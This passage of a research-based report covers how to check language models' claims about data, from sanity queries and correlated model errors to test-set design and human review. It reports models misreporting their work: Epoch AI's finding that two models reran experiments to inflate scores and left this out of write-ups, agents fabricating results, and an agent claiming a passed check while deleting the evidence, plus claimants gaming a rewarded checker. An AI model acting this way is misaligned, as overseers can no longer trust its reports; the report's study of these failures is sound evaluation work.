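Since a model may overlook such faults while it works on a claim, the checker can run a fixed set of tests first. For the sleep claim, one query covers most of them:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) AS row_count,
       COUNT(DISTINCT night) AS nights,
       COUNT(minutes_asleep) AS sleep_values,
       MIN(night) AS first_night,
       MAX(night) AS last_night,
       MIN(minutes_asleep) AS shortest,
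       MAX(minutes_asleep) AS longest,
       SUM(CASE WHEN minutes_asleep > minutes_in_bed
                THEN 1 ELSE 0 END) AS impossible
FROM sleep
WHERE night BETWEEN '2026-11-16' AND '2026-11-29';
```

For the watch in the example, `nights` would be 11, and the checker could stop there and return "not enough information". More rows than nights would point to naps or duplicates. A shortest night of zero would suggest that something had filled the gaps with zeros, and a longest night of 7.5 would suggest that some values are in hours. Nobody can sleep longer than they are in bed, so the last column should be zero. Someone should choose the limits, like the tolerance for rounding, before seeing the verdict.

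General tests like these don't account for what is normal in a particular group of patients. Girshovitz, Ambus and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Data Pecking*, had GPT-4o look up such facts and turn them into tests. One test for a dataset on type 2 diabetes checks that between 55% and 70% of the patients also have fatty liver disease. The researchers distinguish three levels of test. The first checks whether a column exists and has values, the second checks the overall distribution of the values, and the third checks patterns within a group, such as women with a certain condition. The third level matters because shuffling a column, which gives every patient another patient's result, doesn't change the overall distribution.

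The system wrote 55 to 73 tests for each of four patient groups, but only 43–61% of the tests used an accurate reference value. Nearly all the tests failed in the groups with detailed results, including 54 of 60 for type 2 diabetes and 71 of 73 for high blood pressure. A failed test was therefore weak evidence that a dataset was unusually bad. Some failures were also expected, because one of the datasets deliberately includes more people from groups that medical research has neglected, so its patients differ from the national average even if every record is right. Before a hospital used such tests to block verdicts, someone would have to check the reference values and remove the tests that don't suit its patients.

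### What agents catch when they check their own results

An agent can inspect its results and try again, but this mainly fixes mistakes that cause a crash or an empty result, as it does for CEDAR's and PHIA's agents.

Yan and colleagues tried to make more errors visible with software that sits between the agent and the data and compares each step with what it has recorded about the tables. If the agent filters for "United States" and a complete list of the column's values contains only "USA" and "Canada", the software rejects the query and shows the agent the list. It doesn't reject the query if it has seen only a sample of the column, since "United States" might appear in the rest. The software also stopped an agent that tried to place two top-five rankings side by side without saying how to match them. DS-STAR had run the same join, which paired every row of one ranking with every row of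 the other and produced 25 rows.

The full system made 289 silent errors on the 1,054 tasks, compared with 405 for DS-STAR. The two systems also differ in other ways, so a fairer comparison is with the same system after the researchers switched off its checks, feedback and automatic repairs. That version made 377 silent errors, so these features removed about a quarter of them.

They reduced some types of error much more than others. Errors in transforming data, such as bad joins, occurred in 12.4% of DS-STAR's delivered results and 3.7% of the new system's. Errors in selecting the data or the scope of the analysis fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A bad join can change the number of rows, which software can detect. Choosing time in bed instead of time asleep produces 11 sensible values and a sensible average, so nothing prompts the software or the agent to check again. The same is true of a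 window that is one day out, or a definition the claimant didn't intend. Rossiello and Subramanian, whose system checks generated code for faults such as unknown columns, list statistical validity among the problems they haven't solved.

Repairs can also turn a crash into a silent error. An agent whose query fails because a column doesn't exist may switch to another column that does. *DSAEval* (2026) reports that agents often respond to an error with small local edits that miss its cause, and that some final reports contain invented results. *BixBench3* (2026) includes a category for agents that write made-up or placeholder values instead of calculating them from the real data. In *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), which analyses 22 incidents in a working agent system, the model sometimes received an error log in its input and turned it into a confident false report. A checker should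 therefore take its figures directly from the program's output.

Agents could instead ask about a choice that the data can't settle, but they rarely recognize when they should. Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026), in *Ambig-DS*, gave five agents prediction tasks with two plausible target columns, named only `val_1` and `val_2`. The agents, including ones running on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the wrong column in 39–63% of the tasks, about what guessing would give, because the researchers had designed the columns to be indistinguishable. More worryingly, the agents never mentioned the ambiguity. When they could ask one question, the answer recovered much of the lost accuracy. But prompts that encouraged questions led the agents to ask about clear tasks too, and more cautious prompts led them to guess silently again.

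## Checking statements made by another language model

If an agent picks the wrong column without saying so and reports the result, that result becomes a claim to check. A checker that runs on the same model, or a similar one, may pick the same column and confirm the mistake. A model can also write hundreds of statements about a dataset in a few minutes, so nobody will read every query, and even a low rate of missed errors leaves many false statements. The model that made the statements has usually analysed the data with its own code, so it may have tried many analyses and reported only the one that looked best.

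### When claimant and checker make the same mistake

Suppose the claimant and the checker each write programs to compute the same quantities, and each gets 10% of them wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 1% of the quantities. If the checker fails on half of the quantities that the claimant gets wrong, both are wrong on 5%.

| Out of 1,000 claims | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
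|---|---|---|
| Both programs are right | 810 | 850 |
| Only the checker's is wrong (a false alarm) | 90 | 50 |
| Only the claimant's is wrong (the checker catches it) | 90 | 50 |
| Both are wrong | 10 | 50 |

When both programs are wrong, the false claim passes if they return the same number, for example because both left out the last day. The checker that shares the claimant's mistakes can therefore miss five times as many errors. Yet it would seem better in daily use, because it agrees with the claimant more often and raises fewer false alarms.

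Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when different companies had built them. On legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% agreement among models that failed. Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest.

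Separately written programs also share mistakes, even though their writers have no list of options to choose from. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs failed together more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran 48 of the agents' programs on a million random inputs, and at least two programs failed on 429 of them, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs had calculated the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Switching programming languages often didn't help. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

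Models can also interpret a data question in the same way. Xu and colleagues found 17 BIRD questions on which all four of their Claude and GPT-6 models rejected the benchmark's reading and chose the same alternative. One question asks how many people with a certain diagnosis had a normal protein level. The models counted 37 patients, while the reference query counted 780 laboratory records. The models' reading is more sensible here, but a checking model from another company would confirm "37" without indicating that the question could be read another way.

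Shared training data is a likely source of such habits. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), which tested GPT-4o and older models, reports that 44% of the bugs these models produced were identical to bugs in the code's history. Running the same model again may not help either, because it can misread a question the same way every time, as *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) points out. High confidence doesn't rule out a shared mistake. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers, both with high confidence, although the sample was small.

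When one model grades others, mistakes they share can look like favouritism. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, and it overrated the less accurate ones, especially those from the same company. This happened because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. Models may also actually favour their own output. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research on this, and the concern has led many researchers to use a separate model as the judge.

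### What reduces shared mistakes

Using a different model helps more than changing the language or the prompt. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. They let three programs vote on each result and compared the gain in reliability with the gain expected if the programs failed independently.

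| What the three programs had in common or not | Share of the possible gain if the same | Share if different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Even with different models, voting achieved less than half of the possible gain. The most reliable pair of models reached 97%, slightly below the 98% its stronger member reached alone. For SQL, *Query and Conquer* (2025) reports that pooling queries from several models typically added 0.5 to 1 percentage point of accuracy.

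Ron and colleagues report a larger benefit. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. But most of the improvement came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been about 173.

A checker can make better use of a second model by treating disagreement as a warning. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best model's 90.5%, but all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions. A person who reviewed every question on which the models disagreed would have missed almost no errors, but would have had many more questions to review.

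Disagreement between models can also be useful when they judge a query by reading it. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, GPT-4o's and Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings of the same queries had a correlation of only 0.43. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the two models' ratings scored 0.77 and 0.78 separately and 0.82 when combined.

With a more exact specification, the claimant and the checker don't have to guess the same interpretation. Xu and colleagues tested four models on a set of BIRD questions. The models answered 49–74% correctly from the original wording, and 96–100% when given an exact description of the calculation. Such a description gives away much of the solution, so a normal definition of a claim would help less. A definition also adds a shared source of error, because both programs will follow it even if it is wrong. A person should therefore review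 the definition, which is usually much shorter than the code.

The checker should also write its program before it sees the claimant's. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had models write tests for faulty programs. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when the models wrote them after the faulty code, and 25% when they worked from the task description alone. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that when models saw faulty code, only 3% of their tests exposed the fault, and many passed the faulty behaviour. Similarly, a checker that reads a query with `>=` may accept it as a test of "more than 8,000 steps". Once the checker has its own result, it can use the claimant's code to find out why the two results differ.

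### True numbers that mislead

An independent checker can confirm every number in a report that still gives the wrong impression. Suppose the health app tells its user, "Your resting heart rate has fallen by four beats a minute since the last week of October." These are the weekly averages:

| Week beginning | Resting heart rate | Change by the latest week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October | 58 | 0 |
| 12 October | 58 | 0 |
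| 19 October | 59 | −1 |
| 26 October | 62 | −4 |
| 2 November | 60 | −2 |
| 9 November | 59 | −1 |
| 16 November | 58 | 0 |
| 23 November | 58 | – |

The claim is true, but the user had a cold in the last week of October, and their heart rate is now back where it was at the start of the month. A query that tests only the claim will support it. To notice the problem, the checker also has to calculate the change from the neighbouring weeks. It could then report that the claim holds, but that no other starting week gives a fall of more than two beats.

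The choice of group can mislead in the same way. Suppose an app maker reports that users under 30 slept 12 minutes longer after trying a new feature. If only 200 of its 1,000 users are under 30, and the other 800 slept five minutes less, users slept 1.6 minutes less on average. The checker would find this by running the same calculation for every age group and for everyone together. To catch a misleading choice of measure, it would have to repeat the test with other columns that fit the claim's wording, as with the fund whose trading rose in dollars and fell in shares.

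A single favourable choice is weak evidence of deliberate selection, because a claimant that picked one of the seven earlier weeks at random would pick the most favourable one time in seven. A pattern across many claims is stronger evidence. If reports each contained ten independent claims of this kind and the weeks were picked at random, six or more claims would use the most favourable week in only about one report in 1,000.

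These extra queries are quick to run, but someone has to decide which alternatives count. The queries also can't show how many other analyses the claimant tried. A model that tests 200 relationships where none exists will find about ten that are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If it reports only those ten, rerunning its code will reproduce all of them. The checker needs the claimant's full log, including the about 190 tests that the report left out.

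### Write-ups that depart from the results

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, describes a case of such selection by two leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training a model. The researchers compared the results with those of a recent human-designed method that neither model had seen.

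Both models struggled and then repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model), but in its write-up it mentioned them only in passing and for some of the measures. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but omitted that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both.

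Rerunning the code that calculated the reported scores would have exposed little of this:

| What the write-up conveyed | Would recalculating the score expose the problem? | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The new method scores higher | No, since the best run did reach that score | The scores of all runs, or several fresh ones |
| Sol's method gives a useful gain | No, since its training was also slower | Comparing scores after equal training time |
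| The described mechanism causes the gain | No | Training again without the mechanism |
| The idea is new | No | Comparing it with earlier research |

A checker with the complete log could do the calculations that the first two rows give as remedies. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, and 15% after allowing for the slower training and excluding gains from reruns.

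Rerunning code works much better against invented numbers. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's documentation for the model acknowledges cases of it "fabricating research results". If a model made up a figure, a correct calculation on the data will seldom reproduce it. A checker should ask for the data and the code rather than rely on a table of intermediate values, which the model could also have made up.

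A language model's report that its check passed can be misleading. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to make a slow database query faster without changing its output. In the run that failed, the agent tried the original query twice, stopping it after 60 seconds the first time and after five minutes and two seconds the second. It then copied the database, added indexes (lookup structures that speed up searches) to the copy, and ran the original query there. It compared that output with the output of its new query on the unmodified database. The two matched, and the agent reported that its check had passed.

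The comparison was unsound because the original query returned only 500 rows and some rows tied for the last places. A database may break ties differently when it has indexes, so the copy's output could differ from the correct one. The new query failed the benchmark's hidden test. The agent had also deleted the copied database and both outputs, leaving nothing for a reviewer to inspect.

Repeating the agent's check would probably have produced another pass. Running both queries on the original database would have exposed the mistake. In a successful run of the same task, the original query finished in five minutes and three seconds. A checker should therefore treat "my test passed" as a claim about the specific comparison the agent ran, and run the comparison that the task requires.

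### Weaker checkers of stronger models

Kwok and colleagues used a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to evaluate the records of both runs. Its written reasoning reliably noted that the agent had tested the original query on a modified database, but its scores reflected this much less clearly. On a five-point scale, it gave the two runs the same score in 88 of 100 evaluations. When the researchers used a 20-point scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, the correct run ranked higher in 77 of 100.

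Even such imperfect judgements can improve a stronger model's results. GPT-5.5 completed 83.1% of a set of command-line tasks. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among five attempts at each task, the figure rose to 86.5%. A perfect chooser would have reached 92.1%.

But checking by reading becomes less reliable as the model being checked gets stronger. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.72 at telling its own right queries from wrong ones, and 0.68 when the stronger GPT-4.1-mini had written them. The judges that Kim and colleagues tested also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they rejected correct answers to questions they had answered incorrectly.

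A calculation avoids much of this problem, which is the best argument for checking claims with code. Suppose a very capable model builds an elaborate system for predicting sleep and writes that its predictions for the last 30 nights were within 15 minutes of the recorded values on average. A small model that could not have built the system can still check this claim by subtracting each prediction from the recorded value and averaging the sizes of the differences. If the average is 22 minutes, the claim is false.

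CLAIMDB provides some evidence that a weaker model can check a stronger one's statements: GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each rejected 95% of the false claims that the larger GPT-5 had written. However, GPT-5 made those claims false on purpose, and a strong model's accidental mistakes may be harder to catch because a weaker model could easily make them too.

The weaker model still has to write the right query. If the model that made the claim disputes the verdict, the two models can compare programs to find the line that makes their results differ. A person can then decide which version fits the definition of the claim, without judging which model's argument is better. This doesn't work for a claim that an analysis was appropriate or that an idea is new, because no single calculation can settle it.

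### If passing the check earns a reward

A developer could train the claimant to make claims that pass, or publish only the claims that do. This is meant to improve accuracy, but the claimant could also pass more often by making less informative claims. Suppose a supported claim earns one point, a contradicted claim loses one, and an undecidable claim earns nothing. A specific claim with a 70% chance of being true and a 30% chance of being contradicted earns 0.4 points on average. "You slept on at least one night last week" earns a full point but gives the user no useful information. A vague claim such as "your sleep was fairly steady" is hard to contradict, and a claim based on a carefully chosen starting week passes as easily as one based on a fair starting week.

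Training could also teach the claimant to copy the checker's mistakes. In the example with shared mistakes, the checker was wrong about 100 of the 1,000 quantities. If the claimant learned to match the checker's result every time, its measured error rate would fall to zero while its real error rate would stay at 10%.

These are arguments about incentives, and direct evidence is limited. Kwok and colleagues used a checker's score as part of the reward to train Qwen3-8B, a small model, on mathematics problems. The model needed about 10% fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy, so rewarding a check can be useful. But the reward also depended on whether the final answer was correct, and the checker's score counted for relatively little. The experiment didn't measure whether statements about data become vaguer or more selective.

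The Epoch AI test is more relevant to the concern, although it used finished models and didn't train them on the verdicts. The models had a score to beat, and Owen and Bye report that both continued the reruns after recognising that these would falsely inflate their results.

The developer can make evasion harder by choosing the questions. If the claimant must report average sleep to the nearest ten minutes for every week, it can't replace a difficult claim with a trivial one or leave out a bad week. The developer can also build a second checker on a different model and not use it in training or in deciding what to publish. If the second checker starts rejecting more of the claims that the first one accepts, the claimant may be learning to exploit the first checker's mistakes.

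## Testing the checker and reviewing its code

Two checkers can agree and both be wrong, so anyone deciding whether to rely on a checker has to test it on claims with known answers. Published scores are a poor substitute because they come from other databases, other kinds of claims and mostly older models.

### Building a test set

The test claims should be about the data that the checker will work on. Someone who knows that data needs to write a reference query for each claim. Running the query on a fixed copy of the data gives the correct value, and the claim is true if it states that value.

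The tester can make a false claim that is nearly right by changing one detail of the reference query and using the new result. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (2020) describes such "neighbour" queries, which swap a column, a comparison, a number or a text value, or drop part of a condition. In the step query, changing `>` to `>=` returns 5, so "more than 8,000 steps on five days" is a false claim that a checker will support if it confuses the two comparisons. A claim of one day would be much easier to reject. If no day had exactly 8,000 steps, both queries would return the same number, and the tester would need another week of data to distinguish them.

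A tester can create undecidable claims by writing about something the data never recorded or by damaging a copy of the data. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) damaged the data behind questions about spreadsheets and other data files, either by deleting something the answer depended on or by adding a contradiction. A model got a full point for declining with the right reason, and half a point for noticing the problem but answering anyway. GPT-5.5 did best of eight models, with 24% of the possible points. Across all models, the score was 16.5% when something was missing and 0.5% when the data contradicted themselves. A tester who only removes data would therefore miss the harder case of contradictory data, such as two different sleep records for the same night.

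The tester should also list what the test set leaves out. The tool that Girshovitz and colleagues built for patient data reports which columns none of its tests touched. A similar list for a checker could show which tables and types of claim were not tested, since a good score on claims about counts is little evidence that the checker can handle claims about trends.

### Planted errors and natural ones

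A checker may catch planted errors more easily than the ones a claimant makes by accident. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested this on code that describes computer chips. Twelve models judged whether the code was correct without running it. Some faulty versions contained real mistakes by language models, and others had one deliberate change, such as a swapped operator. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real faults (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that planted faults are easier to spot because they change one visible symbol, while a model's own faults sit in code that it wrote to look right. When the claims are about data, planting an error by changing a number at random also fails to reproduce the misleading column names and ambiguous phrases that lead claimant and checker into the same mistake.

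Filtering can remove the easiest planted errors. *FLAWS* (2025) used models to insert errors into scientific papers, then filtered out the invalid and easy ones, which left 39% of one model's errors and 7% of another's. Planted errors may be inadequate even when they resemble natural ones, though the evidence for this is indirect because it comes from training rather than testing. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), planted arithmetic errors covered at least 95% of the errors the models made naturally, but training on them didn't teach the models to correct their own.

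The claimant itself is the better source of false claims. The tester can have it answer questions that have reference queries, keep its wrong answers, and add real errors that people find later.

Every label needs rechecking, however the tester makes the claims. *Why Stop at One Error?* (2025), which plants errors in data-analysis code, includes a separate step that compares the code with the original question, because a method that looks wrong may be the one the question requires. Mahmud found that six of 120 designs labelled faulty were correct, and that these six accounted for half of the apparent missed faults. A sample of the checker's apparent successes needs rechecking too, because if the tester rechecks only its apparent mistakes, every correction will raise its score.

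### Reporting the results

With three kinds of claim and three verdicts, there are nine counts to report:

| Claim | Verdict "supported" | Verdict "contradicted" | Verdict "not enough information" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Right | False alarm | Unnecessary abstention |
| False | Missed error | Right | Unnecessary abstention |
| Undecidable | Unfounded verdict | Unfounded verdict | Right |

Dividing each count by its row total gives rates that don't depend on the mix of claims in the test. The share of flags that are correct does depend on that mix, so the tester has to calculate it separately, using the share of false claims expected in use.

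Checkers with similar overall accuracy can make very different errors. In Mahmud's test, GPT-4.1 judged 69.7% of the designs correctly and Llama 3.3 70B judged 66.2% correctly. GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of the faulty designs and rejected 58.8% of the correct ones, while Llama missed 26.3% of the faulty designs and rejected 41.2% of the correct ones. GPT-4.1 would be a much better choice for someone who wanted to let few faults through, but it would flag most of the correct code.

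A verdict can also be right for the wrong reason. Llama marked 74% of the faulty designs as faulty but identified the fault in only 41%. Similarly, a claim checker can reject a false claim because a wrong query happens to return a result that contradicts it. The tester can find such cases by comparing the results of the checker's query and the reference query on several altered copies of the data.

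### How many claims a test needs

A checker that misses no errors in a small test may still miss many in use. Suppose it misses a share *r* of false claims, and that its mistakes on different claims are independent. The probability that none of *n* false claims gets through is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *r* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*

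because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 60 false claims and no missed errors, the tester can say that the miss rate is below about 5%. "Below 1%" takes 300 false claims, and "below 0.1%" takes 3,000. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed none of the 114 faulty designs in Mahmud's test, which supports a miss rate below about 2.6%.

Showing that a checker's miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 false claims if it misses none, 473 if it misses one, and 628 if it misses two. A good checker may well need more than 300, because one with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 300.

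When the checker misses some errors, the tester can calculate an exact interval instead. CEDAR missed about five of 48 false claims, or 10%, and the 95% interval for its miss rate is about 3% to 23%.

These figures assume that the test claims are independent, but often they aren't. If 300 claims come from ten sentence templates, and the checker tends to get all the claims from a template right or all of them wrong, the test provides an amount of evidence closer to that of ten independent claims than of 300. Ten claims without a miss support only a miss rate below 26%. The same calculation applies to false alarms, using the number of true claims tested, and to each type of claim that needs its own guarantee.

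The tester should set the number of claims in advance and withhold some of them from the developers. If the developers correct the checker until it passes on the claims they can see, its score on those claims no longer shows how well it will do on new ones. The tester should also run a new test whenever the model or prompt changes.

### Tests that need no correct answer

Reference queries take a lot of work, but some tests don't need them. *Metamorphic testing* changes the input in a way that has a known effect on the output and checks for that effect. *MT-Teql* (2020) explains the idea with the sine function. Because sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*), a sine program that returns different values for *x* and π − *x* has a bug, even if nobody knows the right value.

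For a checker, the most informative change is one that should alter the result. Take the claim "You took more than 8,000 steps on four days", which is true of the example week, and suppose that the checker's query is

```sql
SELECT 4 AS days;
```

It returns 4 and the verdict is "supported", which is correct. The query never looked at the data, though, and a person who sees only the result can't tell. The next table shows what this query and three others return after the tester changes one thing at a time in a copy of the data:

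| Change to the data | Correct query | Query with `>=` | Query that leaves out Sunday | `SELECT 4` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Rows in reverse order | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Wednesday from 6,310 to 9,310 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Friday from 8,000 to 8,001 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Sunday from 7,150 to 9,150 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Each of the last three changes adds one day above 8,000 steps, so the count should rise by one and the claim should become false. The constant doesn't change. The query with `>=` fails the Friday test, and the query that leaves out Sunday fails the Sunday test. Finding these mistakes doesn't require knowing that the original count was 4. The best places to make changes are therefore values at the threshold and days at the edge of the period.

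The tester should rerun the saved query on the changed table rather than let the checker write a new one, because a checker that has seen the changed table could pass by writing `SELECT 5`. The tester should then run the whole checker separately, starting from the claim, to see whether its verdict follows the data.

Other changes to the data should not affect the verdict. One is reversing the rows, but code that always returns the same verdict also passes this test, so it is useful only alongside changes that should alter the verdict. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) also warns that reordering can change the truth of a claim with position words, such as "the first row". Converting sleep from minutes to hours should also leave the verdict unchanged, provided the column's name or description changes too. The checker has to write a new query for this test, because the old one was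 written for minutes and should fail.

Shi and colleagues tried 12 kinds of harmless change. Even the most stable model, Claude Sonnet 5, got 9.1% of the altered cases wrong on questions it had originally answered correctly. Shuffling rows or columns caused comparatively few errors. Adding rows explicitly marked as not being observations caused the most, and every model had trouble leaving them out. Some of the 9.1% may be ordinary variation between runs, so a tester should also repeat the unaltered cases.

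The tester can change the wording instead of the data. "Your step count exceeded 8,000 on four days" should get the same verdict as the original claim. Related claims should also have consistent results. *Input Relation Prompting for Metamorphic Testing on Query-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example of a search for universities in Taiwan, whose results should all appear in a search for universities in Asia. Likewise, every day above 10,000 steps should be among the days above 8,000. In a week with no gaps, the days above 8,000 and the days at or below it should add up to seven. If they add up to eight, one of the queries has probably counted Friday twice.

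Some systems apply such tests automatically to generated SQL. *Validating LLM-Generated SQL Queries through Metamorphic Prompting* (2026) describes MRSQLGen, which rewrites a request and compares the results of the queries. According to the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), MRSQLGen checks whether one result equals, contains or is part of another. *Hallucination Detection for LLM-based Text-to-SQL Generation via Two-Stage Metamorphic Testing* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports F1 scores of about 69% to 83% for detecting wrong queries with such tests, so the tests still make many mistakes.

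Rewording a claim can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. If the model always uses time in bed for "sleep", every version of the claim will get the same wrong result. Changing the data can expose this kind of mistake. If the tester lowers the minutes asleep for one night and leaves the time in bed unchanged, the wrong query will still return the same result.

### Comparing two programs

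The tester can also have two programs written separately for the same claim, preferably by different models or by a model and a person. If they return different results on the same data, either at least one has a mistake or the claim has more than one reading, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If they return the same result, the chance of an accidental slip, such as a mistyped date, is much lower. Agreement is weaker evidence against a misreading, because language models often make the same ones.

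Agreement on one dataset is also weak evidence that two programs do the same thing. The queries with `>` and `>=` return the same count in any week without a day of exactly 8,000 steps. Running both programs on altered copies of the data is a stronger test, but random changes rarely produce a value for which the programs give different results. If daily counts were equally likely to be any number from 0 to 20,000, about one week in 2,900 would contain a day of exactly 8,000. Software can instead take the constants from the two programs and try values just below, at and just above each one.

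When the programs return different results on a copy of the data, the software can keep removing rows as long as the results still differ. Here it would end with a single day of 8,000 steps, for which one program returns 0 and the other returns 1. Anyone can decide whether such a day counts as "more than 8,000 steps" without knowing SQL.

### What people catch when they review a check

A reviewer can read the code, the rows it returned, or an account of the code in plain language. Each hides different mistakes:

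| What the reviewer reads | Mistakes it shows | Mistakes it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| The code | A wrong comparison or a missing filter | A value that the table spells differently |
| The returned rows | A row that doesn't fit the claim | Rows that the query wrongly left out |
| A plain-language account | A definition the reader didn't intend | Anything the account omits or misstates |

The last of these is the only option for many people, and the riskiest. If a language model writes the account, it may describe the claim instead of the program. For example, it might write "This query counts the days with more than 8,000 steps" when the query uses `>=` and so also counts days with exactly 8,000.

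Yuan, Lu and colleagues, in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (July 2026), reduce this risk by translating most of the code with fixed rules. *Literate programming* is the older idea that a program should read as an explanation for people. Their system turns each Python statement into a structured English sentence that keeps the conditions, values and order of steps. A language model then compares these sentences with the user's request and asks about possible mismatches. The user accepts a suggested change, keeps the line or explains what they meant, and the system repairs the code. Automated tools check some of the remaining technical details.

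The researchers judged that a reader could recognise 82–83% of about 400 bugs by DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 from the English account. Nearly half of those came from requests that left a choice open, such as whether to drop certain records. Most of the others involved details of Python, especially what a library function does, as with the window of 48 in the moving average of temperature.

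Before review, between 28.7% and 73.2% of the generated programs passed all their tests, depending on the model and the set of tasks. With the system, 65.4% to 93.5% did. But the "users" in this experiment were language models that could always consult a correct program. In a study with eight real people, half of them experienced programmers, the pass rate was between the simulated results for the two models. That study included only 16 attempts with the method, on tasks that the first version of the code had failed.

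The questions can also become a burden. GPT-5.4 asked about nine questions per ordinary task and 86 per task in quantitative finance, and between a third and a half of them led to no change in the code. The researchers also did not separately measure how faithful the English account was, and a language model still describes the library calls.

Readers can miss flaws in an analysis even when its explanation is accurate. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, corrected explanations of analyses by Llama 3.1 70B by hand and showed them to ten marketing and sales staff. They warned the participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus to those who found the most. Participants still missed serious flaws, including some that none of the ten noticed. Five of the ten noticed that an analysis meant to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 had tested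 only $1,000.

When Virk and Liu showed a new group an analysis in separate steps, eight of nine people noticed the price problem. When they also listed alternatives to each step, four of nine did. Alternatives seemed to help with some other tasks, but the groups were too small for firm conclusions. Participants found it harder to notice something missing, such as the effect of holidays on sales, than to spot an explicit mistake. A reviewer might therefore do better with a list of questions, such as whether the query covers every day of the period.

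Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, watched 22 professional analysts check AI-generated analyses. The analysts usually started with the explanation and the code, and often turned to the data tables once something looked wrong. One noticed in the data that an analysis of the brand Nivea had left out "Nivea Men". Another used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should look like, saw that the actual result matched, and approved a wrong analysis. A reviewer can avoid this mistake by working out one or two rows from the raw data before reading the explanation.

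Complex queries are hard for people to debug even when they know something is wrong. Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, gave 16 people faulty queries with difficult features such as recursion, and allowed up to 20 minutes for each. The participants finished 37 of 59 attempts, and 24 of the 37 repairs were correct. With access to GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, they produced a correct repair in 23 of 43 attempts. GPT-5.4 alone succeeded on the same queries 90–100% of the time. Participants often gave the model only part of the query, sometimes because they wanted to solve the problem themselves.

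In that study, 13 of the 16 participants traced a repaired query clause by clause, and 13 ran a repaired query to see whether the output looked right. Only three compared individual rows with the requirements. One built a small table to make the fault visible, like the single day of 8,000 steps. The typical participant spent 5.5 minutes understanding a query and 1.3 minutes verifying the repair.

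These studies suggest that people should answer questions about meaning and software should trace complicated code. A reviewer can decide whether a nap counts as sleep more reliably than they can follow a recursive query. But in Yuan and colleagues' system, a language model finds the questions, so the user may never look at a line that it didn't flag.

### Proving code against a confirmed statement

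If a person can confirm exactly what a program should do, software can sometimes prove that the program does it. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, called Astrogator, for Ansible, a language for setting up servers and other computers. The user confirms a statement such as "move file from remote '/scratch/file.txt' to remote '/home/user/data.txt'", which reads almost like English but gives each phrase one defined meaning. Astrogator then works out what the generated script would do in every possible case and compares this with the statement.

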